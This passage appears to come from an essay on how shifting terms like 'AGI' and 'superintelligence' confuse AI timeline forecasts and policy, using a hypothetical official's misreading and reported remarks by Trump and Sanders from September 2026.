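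Suppose an official reads a report that Amodei expects AGI as early as 2026 and takes AGI to mean human-level AI. The official adds about twenty years for the step to superintelligence, in line with Müller and Bostrom's survey, and concludes that superintelligence is unlikely before the mid-2040s. But Amodei gave 2026 as his earliest date for machines of that kind. Because the report replaced his term with "AGI", the official accepts his forecast but overestimates the time left for preparation by two decades.

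Clearer terms would help readers tell whether two forecasters disagree about the future or only about what a term means, but they would not remove every disagreement about dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, even when they use the same definition.

In a speech at the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump merged the stages in a different way. He said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. Roll Call quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was leading China by a lot. People can measure such a lead if "superintelligence" means today's AI, but not if it means machines far beyond human ability, because nobody has built one yet. A lead in today's models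 also does not show that the leader could control what it built next.

In the same week, Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi on limits to AI, including a ban on superintelligence. Sanders meant machines that do not yet exist, but in Trump's new use of the word, a ban would mean giving up the whole AI industry, in which Trump had just said the United States was winning.
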